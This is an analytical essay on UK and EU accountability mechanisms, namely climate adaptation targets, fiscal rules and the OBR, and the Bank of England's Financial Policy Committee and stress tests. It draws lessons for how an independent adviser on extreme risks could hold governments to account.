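The claimants have since taken their complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which can take several years to reach a judgment. In April 2024 that court found that Switzerland's weak emissions targets violated human rights, and said in one paragraph that countries must also adapt to the most severe or imminent effects of climate change. The UK government wanted Chamberlain to treat the paragraph as a side remark. He declined, but predicted that the Strasbourg court would give countries wide discretion over adaptation, because countries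 have agreed no common target and one country's failure to adapt does little harm to the others. If he is wrong, the UK could have a legal duty to set more precise objectives.

### The targets the committee wrote itself

In 2025, after the committee had failed to get measurable goals from ministers, the government asked for its advice on stronger objectives. Brown, the chair of its adaptation committee, replied in *CCC letter to Minister Hardy* that the country should prepare at a minimum for the weather it would face with 2°C of global warming by 2050. She wrote that the next programme should set long-term objectives, with interim targets every five years.

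The committee also paid two consultancies, AtkinsRealis and Climate Sense, to look for existing targets, indicators and gaps in the data across 14 areas, from health to food security. Their study, *Review of adaptation targets and indicators* (2026), fed into the Climate Change Committee's *A Well-Adapted UK 2026* (2026), the first of the committee's risk assessments to propose solutions as well as describe risks. The report has 21 objectives by the committee's count. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, counts 20 in its summary, *CCC* (2026), along with 39 proposed targets.

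Three of the targets give an idea of how measurable they are.

| Proposed target | How someone could measure it | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Keep temperatures in places of learning between 16°C and 25°C by 2050 | Thermometers that record continuously in a national sample of classrooms | How many hours outside the range count as a failure |
| Keep temperatures in prisons and justice facilities between 16°C and 26°C | The same, in cells and courtrooms | Whether an average across a building can hide a few very hot cells |
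| Equip all emergency services for all weather events by 2030 | Inspections of vehicles, pumps and protective clothing against a list | Who writes the list, and how severe the weather on it is |

The target for schools does well on nearly all of the five tests of an anchor. Anyone can read a thermometer, readings can be continuous, and ministers can change the result by paying for shade, ventilation and air conditioning. The target also measures something close to the harm, since heat makes it harder for children to learn. According to Carbon Brief, the committee estimates that England already loses 4.3% of learning time to high temperatures. The target for emergency services is weaker because it is a capacity indicator, and a fire brigade could own everything on the list and still respond badly to a wildfire.

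Deaths from heat are a harder case. The committee wants to reduce them, and statisticians can estimate them by comparing deaths in a hot spell with the number they would normally expect. But the result depends heavily on the weather. England recorded nearly 3,000 heat-related deaths in the record summer of 2022, and a run of cool summers would lower the count regardless of government policy. Over a longer period, the Climate Change Committee warns that heat could kill more than 10,000 people in an average year by 2050, as summers get hotter and the population ages, so deaths could rise even if a government did a great deal to protect people. A fairer target would be the death rate on days of a given temperature, which would fall if homes and care improved, whatever the weather.

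The thirty-nine targets also lack the common unit that carbon budgets have, so a minister who gives up on cooling prisons does not have to make up for it elsewhere. With so many targets, a government could meet the cheap ones first and announce that it was on course for most of them.

In July 2026 the government adopted part of the advice. The Climate Change Committee's *Response to the government’s new climate adaptation package* welcomed the decision to plan across government for at least 2°C of warming by 2050, and the commitment to set measurable objectives in line with it. In their October 2025 response, ministers had already promised measurable objectives for the programme due in 2028, so the new element was the agreed scenario.

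The scenario is useful in its own right because it specifies how severe the conditions are that hospitals, railways and schools must cope with, though not how well they must cope. Ministers could agree to it without agreeing on how likely 2°C by 2050 is. That makes it easier to ask of a government than a risk limit. An adviser on pandemics could ask for something similar, such as checking every hospital's plans against a virus of stated severity.

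Nobody outside government yet knows what the objectives for 2028 will be. Ministers could adopt the committee's figures, choose easier ones, or set objectives that they call measurable but that can barely be measured. If they choose easier figures, the gap will be visible, but the Act does not require them to explain it, although it would for a carbon budget.

### Other reasons for slow progress

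Adaptation differs from emissions reduction in several ways besides lacking a numerical target, and some of those other differences could explain its slow progress on their own.

The most obvious difference between adaptation and cutting emissions is who is responsible. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) coordinates adaptation, but many of the risks belong to other departments and to local authorities. In its 2024 assessment, which Chamberlain quotes, the committee said that the "machinery of government has been ill-suited" to making adaptation a top priority for other departments, despite officials' best efforts. Defra can ask the health department to cool hospitals, but it does not control the health budget. The energy department, by contrast, runs many of the policies that cut emissions, including the subsidies for wind farms and heat pumps.

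Adaptation is also short of money, and underfunded work tends to go slowly with or without a target. Carbon Brief reports the committee's estimate that adaptation needs at least £11 billion a year of extra investment, with about 36% of it, or roughly £4 billion a year, in areas that the public sector has tended to fund. The flood programme, which ministers call the largest in history, comes to about £1 billion a year. In its emissions response, the UK government cites £63 billion of capital funding for clean energy, climate and nature from a single spending review.

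But the lack of a target may explain some of the shortage of money, because without an agreed level of protection, a department cannot show the Treasury how far its budget falls short. The committee also asked the government to label adaptation spending in its accounts so that people could see the total. The government replied by describing how officials appraise the climate effects of spending bids, but did not promise the labels.

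A third difference is legal force. Ministers must ensure that emissions stay within each carbon budget, whereas an adaptation programme only has to address the risks. Mitigation and adaptation are the closest comparison available, but they therefore differ in both the numerical target and the legal duty. It would be easier to tell which matters more if ministers had a legal duty to meet vague adaptation goals, or a precise goal with no legal duty.

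Comparing sectors within adaptation gives a little evidence about the effect of numerical targets. Water companies have targets for reducing leaks and customers' demand, so the Climate Change Committee can show that they are off course. In 2025 it lowered its delivery grade for the water system because leakage was clearly falling too slowly to meet the target. Delivery was insufficient despite the target. Railways and major roads, which have regulators and long-term public funding, got two of the only three "good" grades for policies and plans, but their delivery was still only "limited". These are few cases, but they suggest that numerical targets make failure easier to see without doing much to correct it, and that regulation and steady funding help at least with planning.

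The committee's work on adaptation is some evidence against the theory that an adviser needs a numerical target to have influence. It has reported on adaptation since 2010 without one, yet it persuaded ministers to plan for the warming it recommended and to promise measurable objectives. Other factors may have helped. The announcement followed heatwaves in May and June 2026 in which more than 2,700 people are thought to have died in England and Wales, according to Met Office figures that Brown cited in the Climate Change Committee's statement. The government had also taken office in 2024 with a manifesto promise to improve resilience. And promising to set objectives costs far less than cooling the country's hospitals. An adviser without a target may be most likely to succeed when it asks ministers for a way to measure their performance, because they can agree to that long before they have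 to spend anything.

Better evidence should arrive after 2028. If the new programme sets real targets while Defra stays in charge and budgets stay about the same, faster delivery would be some evidence that numerical targets help. If ministers also provide more money and a stronger lead department, as the committee would like, the country will probably be safer, but the targets' contribution will be much harder to judge.

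## Fiscal rules: a number that the government can rewrite

Fiscal rules are limits that a government sets on its own borrowing and debt. They give the OBR, Britain's fiscal watchdog, a number that ministers accept as a test of their record, which is something the Climate Change Committee lacks on adaptation. But the Treasury drafts the Charter for Budget Responsibility, which contains the rules, and a chancellor with a majority can replace them with one vote in the House of Commons.

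### How the OBR reaches a verdict

The OBR must judge at least once a year whether the government has met its main fiscal rule or is likely to. By law it can demand any government information it reasonably needs, and the chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its three leaders without the consent of the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs. The committee's report *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) points out that the OBR also produces the government's official forecasts. Only two other national fiscal watchdogs, in Belgium and the Netherlands, do this. Many of the others publish an alternative to the government's own forecast, which is easier for a finance minister to ignore.

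The OBR does not recommend policies. Its influence on the budget comes almost entirely from its judgement of whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules.

For the Budget of 28 October 2026, the OBR began by forecasting the economy, and government departments used its figures to project each tax and benefit. On 18 September it sent the chancellor a forecast that excluded new Budget measures. The Treasury then submitted its planned measures, the OBR checked what they would cost, and ministers made their final decisions on 20 October. The chancellor therefore knew roughly what the OBR's verdict would be while there was still time to change it.

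Headroom is the margin by which the government is forecast to meet its fiscal rule, not money that anyone has saved. If headroom is £10 billion, the forecast can worsen by £10 billion before the government is on course to break the rule.

### A worked example

The main rule requires the current budget to be in surplus in 2029-30. This means revenue must cover day-to-day spending and the wear and tear on public assets, so the government may borrow only to invest. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) gives the following forecast.

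| Forecast for 2029-30 | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,513 |
| Day-to-day spending | 1,409 |
| Wear and tear on public assets | 90 |
| Surplus, or headroom (after rounding) | 15 |

The headroom of £15 billion is about 1% of revenue. Since 2010, half of the OBR's forecasts of borrowing three years ahead have been wrong by more than £34 billion. A one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would use up £13 billion of the headroom, and the rate on ten-year government bonds has varied by about one percentage point since March.

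The OBR therefore puts the chance of meeting the rule at 56%. Raising that chance to 70% would take headroom of about £50 billion, so the chancellor would have to raise taxes or cut spending by another £35 billion a year. Losing £15 billion of headroom would lower the chance by about six percentage points, but it would turn a pass into a fail, which is what newspapers report.

Fiscal policy shows that a government will act on a very uncertain number if it has agreed in advance who produces the number and what counts as failure. This matters for extreme risks, because ministers can dismiss estimates of those risks as too uncertain. But economic forecasters have one big advantage, because events soon show whether they were right. The law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts every year, most recently in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). Someone who estimates the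 yearly chance of a nuclear war can't build up a record like that.

### What chancellors do to stay within the rules

In March 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility told Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, that her £9.9 billion of headroom had disappeared and she was on course to miss her main fiscal rule by about £4 billion. She announced cuts to disability benefits and other spending, which restored her headroom to £9.9 billion. No adviser on climate change has changed a government's plans that quickly. But Labour MPs rebelled, and by July the government had dropped most of the benefit cuts.

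This was part of a pattern. In its July 2025 report, quoted in AJ Bell's *UK public finances on 'unsustainable' path?*, the OBR said that governments had reversed planned tax rises and, more significantly, abandoned planned spending cuts. A forecast shortfall usually leads ministers to produce a plan to close it, but they can meet the rule with a plan that they later drop.

Fuel duty is the clearest example. The OBR may count only current government policy, and for years the stated policy has been that the duty will soon rise. It is due to go up from about 53p to 61p a litre in July 2027, partly by reversing a supposedly temporary 5p cut from 2022. Ministers have delayed that reversal five times, and they have not raised the duty in line with inflation since 2011. The freezes and the cut have cost £139 billion compared with governments' stated plans. If the duty stays frozen, headroom falls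 from £14.5 billion to £10.2 billion, so almost a third of the headroom depends on a tax rise that few people who have followed the issue expect.

The timing of the October measures also helps the government meet the rule. They directly add £8 billion to borrowing this year and £4 billion next year, then reduce it by £4 billion in 2029-30, the year of the test. This may be innocent, since help with energy bills is temporary and new taxes take time to set up. But the forecast date for a current budget surplus keeps getting later, even though the government was on course to meet its main rule at each Budget. The date was 2027-28 in the forecasts of October 2024 and March 2025, then 2028-29 in November 2025, and is now 2029-30.

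Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that the design itself is at fault. Headroom is a small difference between two very large forecasts, so it swings more or less at random, and each swing is described as a "war chest" or a "black hole". Governments can't quickly cut staff or running costs, so he thinks investment absorbs most of the volatility. MPs on the Treasury Committee put more of the blame on chancellors who leave themselves very little headroom. Past chancellors since 2010 have kept close to £30 billion on average, which is twice the present figure but still less than the typical forecast error.

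### Replacing the rules

When a plan no longer fits the rule, a chancellor can also change the rule. These are some of the main targets since 2010.

| Announced | Chancellor | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | George Osborne | Balance the current budget within a rolling five years, after adjusting for booms and recessions |
| 2015 | George Osborne | Run an overall surplus by 2019-20 |
| 2016 | Philip Hammond | Get borrowing below 2% of GDP by 2020-21, with the same adjustment |
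| 2021 | Rishi Sunak | Have debt falling within three years |
| 2022 | Jeremy Hunt | Have debt falling within five years |
| 2024 | Rachel Reeves | Balance the current budget by 2029-30 |

Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR until December 2025, told a House of Lords committee that British fiscal rules last less than two years on average. According to City AM's *Made to be broken?*, he added that no main rule had lasted long enough to be measured against actual results. Every verdict of "on course" since 2010 has therefore been a forecast, and the rule was replaced before the forecast could be checked. By contrast, the UK's first three carbon budgets stayed in force for their full terms.

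The current main rule could last for decades without ever facing that test. Its deadline now moves back a year every year, so a chancellor will always be about three years away from it. The debt rule works similarly. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) warns that a government can meet the debt rule with promises it never fulfils. The committee wants a further commitment that, in normal times, debt in the third year will be lower than in the first, and wants ministers to consult before changing any rule.

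Ministers also choose the definition of debt. In 2024 Reeves switched the debt rule to a measure that subtracts more of the government's financial assets, such as student loans. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says that debt will be lower in 2031-32 than it is now. That is true on the government's chosen measure, which falls from 83.2% of GDP to 81.7%. Under the same plan, the OBR forecasts that debt on the older measure will rise from 92.4% to 94.0%.

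Rewriting the rules can unsettle investors, however. When Andy Burnham was a contender for prime minister in 2026, some bond traders feared that he would borrow more. City AM's *OBR chiefs warn jostling Labour MPs against fiscal rules change* reported his spokesman's promise to keep Reeves's rules, and his government's first Budget kept them. Investors may not consider any particular rule sacred, but they seem to treat a change as a sign of what a government intends.

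In its *Written evidence* to the Lords, the Future Governance Forum, a think tank, says it would rather move away from fixed numbers and let governments rely more on judgement. This would reduce the incentive to aim for a particular figure in a particular year. It would also remove the pass-or-fail test that forced Reeves to respond within weeks.

### The 2022 mini-budget

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, chancellor in Liz Truss's new government, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. The government had declined the OBR's offer to prepare a forecast. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days. Pension funds were selling bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down and forced them to sell more, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to stop the spiral. Within a month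 Kwarteng had lost his job, his successor had reversed most of the tax cuts, and Truss had announced her resignation.

This is some evidence for the value of an independent forecast, though supporters of the OBR often treat it as proof. Investors had less to go on and had reason to suspect that the missing numbers were bad. But the announcement would probably have alarmed them even with a forecast. The tax cuts were very large, the government had just promised to subsidise energy bills, interest rates were rising around the world, and the Bank had announced plans to sell bonds the day before. The pension funds' forced sales then made the fall much worse. Nobody can say how much of the damage came from leaving out the OBR.

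Bondholders, who could sell the same morning, punished the government. The OBR itself did nothing to punish it, since it had published no shortfall and has no power to stop a Budget. An adviser on pandemics would have no such support from investors, because a country's borrowing costs do not jump when it cancels a pandemic exercise.

The episode led to a stronger OBR. Under a 2024 law, the Treasury must ask it for a report before announcing measures above a set size, and the OBR can produce one even if the Treasury does not ask. Ministers also cite the mini-budget when they defend the rules, as one does in a Lords exchange published in Westminster Brief's *Government Performance against Fiscal Rules*. An adviser on extreme risks could ask for a similar right to publish its own assessment when a government makes a major decision without one.

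### Comply-or-explain in the European Union

The European Union reformed its fiscal rules in 2024. Each government now agrees with the other governments on a limit to how fast its net expenditure can grow over at least four years. Net expenditure is roughly public spending minus debt interest, the extra cost of unemployment in a recession, and anything paid for by new taxes. A national government cannot rewrite this limit alone, so the limit constrains it more firmly than a British fiscal rule constrains the British government.

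The reform also strengthened national fiscal councils, the EU's counterparts to the OBR. Their tasks include assessing or producing economic forecasts and checking compliance with national fiscal rules. A government must follow the council's assessment or explain publicly within two months why it has not. Euro-area countries already had a narrower duty of this kind, and Spain has applied comply-or-explain to its council's recommendations since 2013.

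Suppose a finance minister plans a budget around growth of 2% and the council thinks 1% is more realistic. The minister must lower the forecast or defend it in public, and a year later everyone can see who was right. That makes a bad explanation risky, even though the directive sets no penalty for one. A health minister who rejects advice on pandemic preparation may never be proved right or wrong.

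The EU has also relaxed its fiscal rules. In 2025, after Russia's war in Ukraine had made defence more urgent, it allowed more than a dozen countries to exceed their spending limits by up to 1.5% of GDP a year for defence. The exception was public, capped and temporary, which is better than quietly redefining the rule. It also shows that governments will loosen a fiscal rule to prepare for a catastrophe that frightens them enough.

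It is unclear whether fiscal councils work better when they have a numerical rule to enforce. In a 2014 cross-country study, Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda, economists at the International Monetary Fund, found that councils with an explicit role in monitoring fiscal rules were associated with stronger public finances. But countries that care about limiting borrowing are more likely to create both a strict rule and a strong council, so the link may not be causal. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites evidence that independent fiscal institutions reduce government borrowing costs, but this concerns the value of having a council rather than a rule.

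An adviser can sometimes do without a target if it can give a credible numerical estimate of a specific decision's effect. The Congressional Budget Office in the United States has no fiscal rule like Britain's to measure Congress against, but it estimates what each major bill would do. In March 2017 it calculated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured within a decade. The estimate became one of the main arguments against the bill, even though no law had set a maximum number of uninsured people.

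### Catastrophes expressed as debt

Governments already take public debt seriously, so one way to make up for the lack of a number for extreme risks is to estimate how much a catastrophe would add to the debt. The OBR has reported on fiscal risks since 2017. It estimates how much a shock would reduce economic output and tax revenue and how much the government would have to spend, then adds the extra borrowing to the debt. It has done this for past disasters, including the floods of 2007 and 2015. *Box sets » Fiscal risks and sustainability* estimates the direct cost of those floods to the government.

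In July 2025 the OBR estimated that climate damage from just under 3°C of warming could make the economy 8% smaller by the early 2070s. That was three percentage points worse than its estimate a year earlier, according to a post reproduced in Newswav's *UK finances in vulnerable position after reversed spending cuts says OBR* (2025). This year, 8% of GDP is about £250 billion. The government collects about 41% of GDP in revenue, so it would lose roughly £105 billion a year, or seven times the current headroom.

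But that loss has no effect on headroom, because the fiscal rules apply only about three years ahead. The Charter requires the Treasury to respond to the OBR's risk reports, and the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (2025) records that the Treasury took about nine months to answer the September 2024 report. The Treasury therefore publishes a response when the OBR expresses a catastrophe as debt, whereas the government responded to a £4 billion miss on the main rule with an emergency package of spending cuts.

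Even the risk of a disaster before 2029-30 would barely change the central forecast, because the forecast is the median of the possible outcomes and unlikely events hardly move the median. A pandemic with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 3% chance of happening within three years. Given the spread of outcomes that the OBR reports, a 3% chance of a huge loss would lower the central forecast by about £4 billion, and this figure would be almost the same whether the loss was £300 billion or ten times larger. Halving the risk would therefore add at most about £2 billion to headroom, and only if the OBR had included the risk in its forecast. Day-to-day spending on preparation, however, reduces headroom pound for pound.

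That gives chancellors another reason to neglect preparation, besides the political ones. IPPR's think tank response, *OBR fiscal risks report* (2026), makes a related complaint, that the rules reward short-term headroom while long-term pressures such as climate change build up. The main rule restricts investment less than day-to-day spending, so a new laboratory would count against it mainly through depreciation and running costs, though its scientists' salaries would count in full.

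Debt can also be a misleading measure of harm. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, and in March 2021 the OBR lowered its forecast for spending on state pensions because so many older people had died. The accounting was correct, but it recorded those deaths as a saving. The pandemic still looked very bad for the public finances overall, because lockdowns and support for workers cost far more. A disease that killed mainly pensioners and left the economy running could look much less serious. In its October forecast, the OBR included a boost from AI of 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by the medium term. It said the boost could be larger or smaller, but did not estimate the cost of a disaster caused by an AI system. The ratio of debt to GDP would be meaningless as a measure of a catastrophe that ended the British state.

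Expressing a risk as debt is still useful for floods, cyber attacks and moderate pandemics, where much of the harm passes through the budget and the Treasury needs to know what it may have to pay. It also lets a finance minister compare those risks with other demands on the budget. An adviser would need to report deaths separately, and should not treat a modest fiscal cost as evidence of a modest danger.

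A more demanding approach would test whether the government could keep borrowing through a repeat of Covid-19, much as regulators test whether banks could survive a deep recession. The OBR already does something like this for energy prices. Its severe scenario, in which oil stays at or above $100 a barrel throughout 2027, would raise borrowing in 2027-28 by as much as £17 billion. Like planning for 2°C of warming, the test does not require agreement on how likely the scenario is.

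## Financial stability: comply-or-explain without a single target

Parliament created the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) after the 2008 financial crisis to protect the financial system as a whole. The FPC can require regulators to follow its recommendations or explain why they have not, yet no agreed number shows whether the system is stable. This makes the FPC the main counterexample to the argument that an adviser needs a measurable target. The FPC does have some results to measure, because the Bank tests how banks would fare in severe scenarios, though it doesn't estimate how likely those scenarios are.

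The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has to keep inflation at 2%, and the Governor must write an open letter to the chancellor when inflation is more than one percentage point from that target. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) has only a description of its aim. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) defines the purpose of stability as avoiding "serious interruptions" to payments, lending and insurance. It does not define how serious an interruption must be to count, or how rare such interruptions should be.

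### Recommendations and directions

The *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the FPC make recommendations to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, and to the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees markets and the treatment of customers. If the FPC makes a recommendation on a comply-or-explain basis, the regulator must act on it as soon as reasonably practicable or explain in writing what it has not done and why. A recommendation can cover all banks or one type of bank, but not a single named firm.

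In June 2014, for example, the FPC recommended that loans of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. Both regulators complied. A refusal would have been awkward to explain, because anyone could have compared lending figures with the 15% limit. The FPC had no target for stability, but it could still put a number in a particular recommendation.

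A direction is an order that the regulator must obey. The FPC can give one only for tools that the Treasury and Parliament have approved, such as limits on mortgage lending or a minimum ratio of a bank's capital to its total assets. Under section 9S of the Act, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Duty to prepare explanation*, the FPC must explain why it is using the power and why doing so fits its duties.

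The FPC is therefore more than an adviser, and the regulators probably take its recommendations more seriously as a result. They also help to write them. In December 2025 the heads of both regulators were among the FPC's 12 voting members, so a regulator that refused to comply might be rejecting advice its own chief executive had voted for.

The FPC can make recommendations to the Treasury, but the Treasury does not have to comply or explain. Under the *Financial Services Act 2012*, however, the FPC must act on the chancellor's recommendations or give reasons for not doing so, and the Treasury must lay the reply before Parliament. The Bank's Governor answered the chancellor's letter of 26 November 2025 in 23 days (Bailey, 2025), while the Treasury took nine months to respond to the OBR's risk report.

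### Indicators and a published view

The FPC monitors core indicators, including credit growth, household and company debt, and banks' capital. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) puts British companies' net debt at 134% of their earnings, compared with a peak of 230% after the 2008 crisis. That is reassuring, but there is no agreed level of company debt at which the FPC would have failed. Indicators can also conflict. In the same report, debt looked low while share prices looked dangerously high.

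The FPC has to weigh these signals and publish its judgement twice a year. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), it warned that the financing of AI investment was increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", which it thought made trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. Outsiders can dispute this reasoning but cannot use it to calculate a shortfall against a target.

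### The 2025 stress test

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders stand to lose before anyone else does. The Bank compares it with the bank's assets after weighting them by risk, so a risky business loan counts for more than a safe mortgage. A ratio of 14.5% means the bank has £14.50 of the best-quality capital for every £100 of weighted assets.

The 2025 test covered seven banks and building societies that provide about 75% of the sector's lending to British households and businesses. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* describes the scenario, which begins with a breakdown in world trade and a 300% rise in gas prices. The British economy shrinks by 5%, unemployment reaches 8.5%, house prices fall by 28%, and the Bank's interest rate rises to 8%. The lenders estimated their losses, and the Bank adjusted the estimates using its own models.

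| Change in the banks' combined capital ratio | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Starting ratio | 14.5 |
| Income minus running costs | +3.3 |
| Losses on loans, trading and misconduct | −5.6 |
| Riskier assets, tax, dividends and other items | −1.9 |
| Emergency measures, such as cancelling dividends and bonuses | +0.8 |
| Lowest ratio, in the first year (after rounding) | 11.0 |

The legal minimum for the group was 6.2%. The Bank's usual pass mark would have been 7.8%, because it adds a buffer for banks whose failure would do the most damage. In this test the Bank compared individual banks only with their minimums, because it was still assessing the effects of an accounting change. Every bank would also have passed the usual mark. Barclays had the smallest margin, with 9.3% against its minimum of 7.2%.

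The group ended about £60 billion above the stricter mark, but around £45 billion of that margin existed only because the banks started with more capital than the rules required. They could pay much of the excess to shareholders before a real crisis, so the test was better evidence about the banks at the end of 2024 than about the rules. The Bank of England also tested a deeper fall in house prices. A further fall of 10 percentage points would roughly double mortgage losses from £12 billion, and the margin could still absorb the increase.

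A stress test measures something much narrower than financial stability, but it does well on several of the criteria for an anchor. It expresses any capital shortfall as a figure that anyone can read, banks can improve their results by holding more capital, and failure has consequences. After the Royal Bank of Scotland failed the 2016 test, it had to give the regulator a new plan for strengthening its capital.

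The main weakness is that the Bank writes the scenario, judges the results and chooses the pass mark. It now expects to run the test every other year instead of annually. Deloitte, a consultancy, titled its analysis of the 2025 results *The Stress Test That Lost Its Bite* (2025), although capital fell by the same amount as in the previous test. The Bank argues that its changes stopped the new accounting rules from raising capital requirements without good reason and left its tolerance for risk unchanged. Both claims may well be true, but outsiders have to take the second largely on trust because the Bank has never expressed its risk tolerance as a probability of a crisis.

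### How Europe grades explanations

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system and has no binding powers. Recipients of its recommendations must "act or explain", another name for comply-or-explain. Unlike the British system, the ESRB's procedure includes a formal grade for each explanation.

The ESRB's handbook (2016) describes the procedure. Whoever drafts a recommendation should include criteria for compliance, deadlines and a weight for each part. Recipients report what they have done on a standard form. At least two assessors then check each reply, and nobody assesses their own country. The assessment team can ask for more information before it proposes grades to the ESRB's General Board.

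| Response | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Fully compliant | 1 |
| Action | Largely compliant | 0.75 |
| Action | Partially compliant | 0.5 |
| Action | Materially non-compliant | 0.25 |
| Action | Non-compliant | 0 |
| Inaction | Sufficiently explained | 1 |
| Inaction | Insufficiently explained | 0 |

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) gives a well-justified decision not to act as much credit as full compliance, and gives no credit for inaction that is poorly justified. Most comply-or-explain laws have no such check on bad reasons. An adviser on extreme risks could copy the ESRB's scale without a measure of risk, because the assessors judge the argument for acting or not acting.

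The overall grade is less informative because it can hide failures on individual tasks. In the handbook's example, a recipient with seven tasks is materially non-compliant on one, only partially compliant on another, and has explained its inaction on a third. Its weighted average is 0.78, which counts as "largely compliant". If the assessors had rejected the explanation, the average would have dropped to about 0.70, but the overall grade would have stayed the same. An adviser that wanted to embarrass a minister would do better to publish the grade for each task.

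The graders also have a reason to be lenient. Central bank governors hold most of the votes on the General Board, and many of their own institutions receive its recommendations. The ESRB relies on peer pressure and published reports to change behaviour, and governors who expect to be graded next year may put less pressure on their peers.

### Precise and vague recommendations

One of the ESRB's most precise recommendations concerns the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2024) explains that national authorities should start from the gap between a country's credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-term trend. Under the standard formula, the suggested buffer is zero for a gap of up to 2 percentage points, 2.5% for a gap of 10 or more, and 0.3125 × (gap − 2) in between. If credit is 106% of GDP and the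 trend is 100%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%.

Authorities can choose a different buffer, but they must publish the calculation every quarter and explain any departure from the standard method. The calculated number is a starting point for argument rather than a target, but most advisers on extreme risks would not have even that.

Some of the ESRB's requests are vague. In 2021 it asked three EU supervisory bodies to analyse the obstacles to a joint response to cyber attacks, and in 2022 it asked authorities to "closely monitor" weaknesses in commercial property.

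| Recommendation | What recipients had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Countercyclical buffers | Calculate and publish a guide by a set method, and explain departures | All fully or largely compliant |
| Commercial property | Monitor a list of risks at least once a year and cooperate | Most preliminary grades fully or largely compliant |
| Cyber attacks | Consult, then write a report on the obstacles | Largely compliant |

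The first result comes from a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024). The others come from two ESRB reports, both titled *Summary Compliance report*, on commercial property (2025) and cyber attacks (2026).

The precision of the advice made little difference to the grades. The most likely reason is that vague advice is easy to follow. The ESRB had set only formal criteria for the cyber analysis, such as consulting the European Central Bank, and delivering the analysis counted for 90% of the grade, so a high grade is weak evidence that Europe is better prepared for a cyber attack.

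Even the precise recommendation was mainly about how authorities decide on capital requirements, not how much capital they end up requiring. Italy and Spain had buffers of zero when Covid-19 arrived, so their authorities had nothing to release. This was consistent with the formula, because credit in both countries had been below its trend for years. A recipient can follow a clear method and still be unprepared for a shock the method was not designed to predict.

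In 2018 the FPC examined how much pension funds had borrowed to invest in government bonds, and called for closer monitoring. The funds' forced selling after the 2022 mini-budget showed that monitoring was not enough. In March 2023 the FPC recommended that the Pensions Regulator set a minimum standard, and judged that funds should be able to withstand a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in bond yields. The regulator put that figure into its guidance the next month, even though it has no statutory duty to comply or explain. But nobody wanted to be seen resisting the figure after a crisis, and it might have met much more opposition in 2018.

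### Whether anyone can hold the FPC to account

Critics of bodies like the FPC complain that nobody can tell when they succeed. Britain has not had a banking crisis on the scale of 2008 since the FPC received its full legal powers in April 2013. By the same calculation used for nuclear war, 13 years without one are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 21%.

The incentives also favour inaction, as they do for ministers. Making banks hold more capital annoys banks, borrowers and the chancellor straight away, while doing too little may draw no criticism until a crash. In his letter of October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, asked the FPC to complete its reforms of capital rules "as quickly as possible" and said he expected further proposals. He also wanted it to improve access to home ownership without endangering stability. Regular statistics track lending and home ownership, but not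 a slightly higher chance of a crash.

Recent decisions partly support the critics. In December 2025 the FPC lowered its benchmark for banks' capital requirements from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning* (Norman, 2026) reported plans in July for broader changes, even as the Bank warned of growing economic risks. According to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026), the FPC kept the 13% benchmark in November.

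The FPC's defenders can reply that it gave reasons. It said that banks' assets had become less risky on average, that some banks mattered less to the system than before, and that regulators had become better at measuring risk. It also said that cutting requirements much further could reduce economic growth in the long run. Critics can challenge each of these claims. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) and its predecessors give a public account of each policy meeting, and FPC members answer questions from MPs. The law also requires the FPC to report on how far its earlier actions have worked.

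MPs were concerned about this before the FPC had its powers. The Treasury Committee's *Financial Services Bill* (2012) covered indicators of financial stability and parliamentary scrutiny of the FPC's tools. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, proposed a stronger remedy in *Unelected Power* (2018), in which elected politicians would set or approve the standard of resilience and the central bank would then maintain it. Published reasons help people judge individual decisions, but such a standard would make it easier to notice a gradual loosening over ten years.

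### How far the example transfers

An adviser on extreme risks would mostly write to ministers, who have to find money for whatever they accept. A bank regulator can comply by changing a rule, which it has the staff and legal powers to enforce, and the banks and their customers pay. So the FPC's experience is weak evidence of whether comply-or-explain would work on a reluctant health secretary. It is more relevant where a regulator already has suitable powers. For instance, the Health and Safety Executive inspects laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and an adviser could recommend stricter rules to it.

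Banking crises are also far more common than global catastrophes. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, estimated in 2010 that a country has one every 20 to 25 years on average. Distinguishing a yearly risk of 5% from one of 2.5% would take about 400 years of records from one country. Researchers who combined records from 20 countries could in principle do it in 20 years, though in practice they would need longer because crises spread across borders. Nobody can combine records in this way for a disaster that strikes the whole world at once.

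The Bank also bases the size of each shock in its stress tests on past crises, then adjusts it for current weaknesses. Designers of a test for an engineered virus or an out-of-control AI system would have much less history to draw on, and could more easily choose a scenario that everyone was likely to pass.

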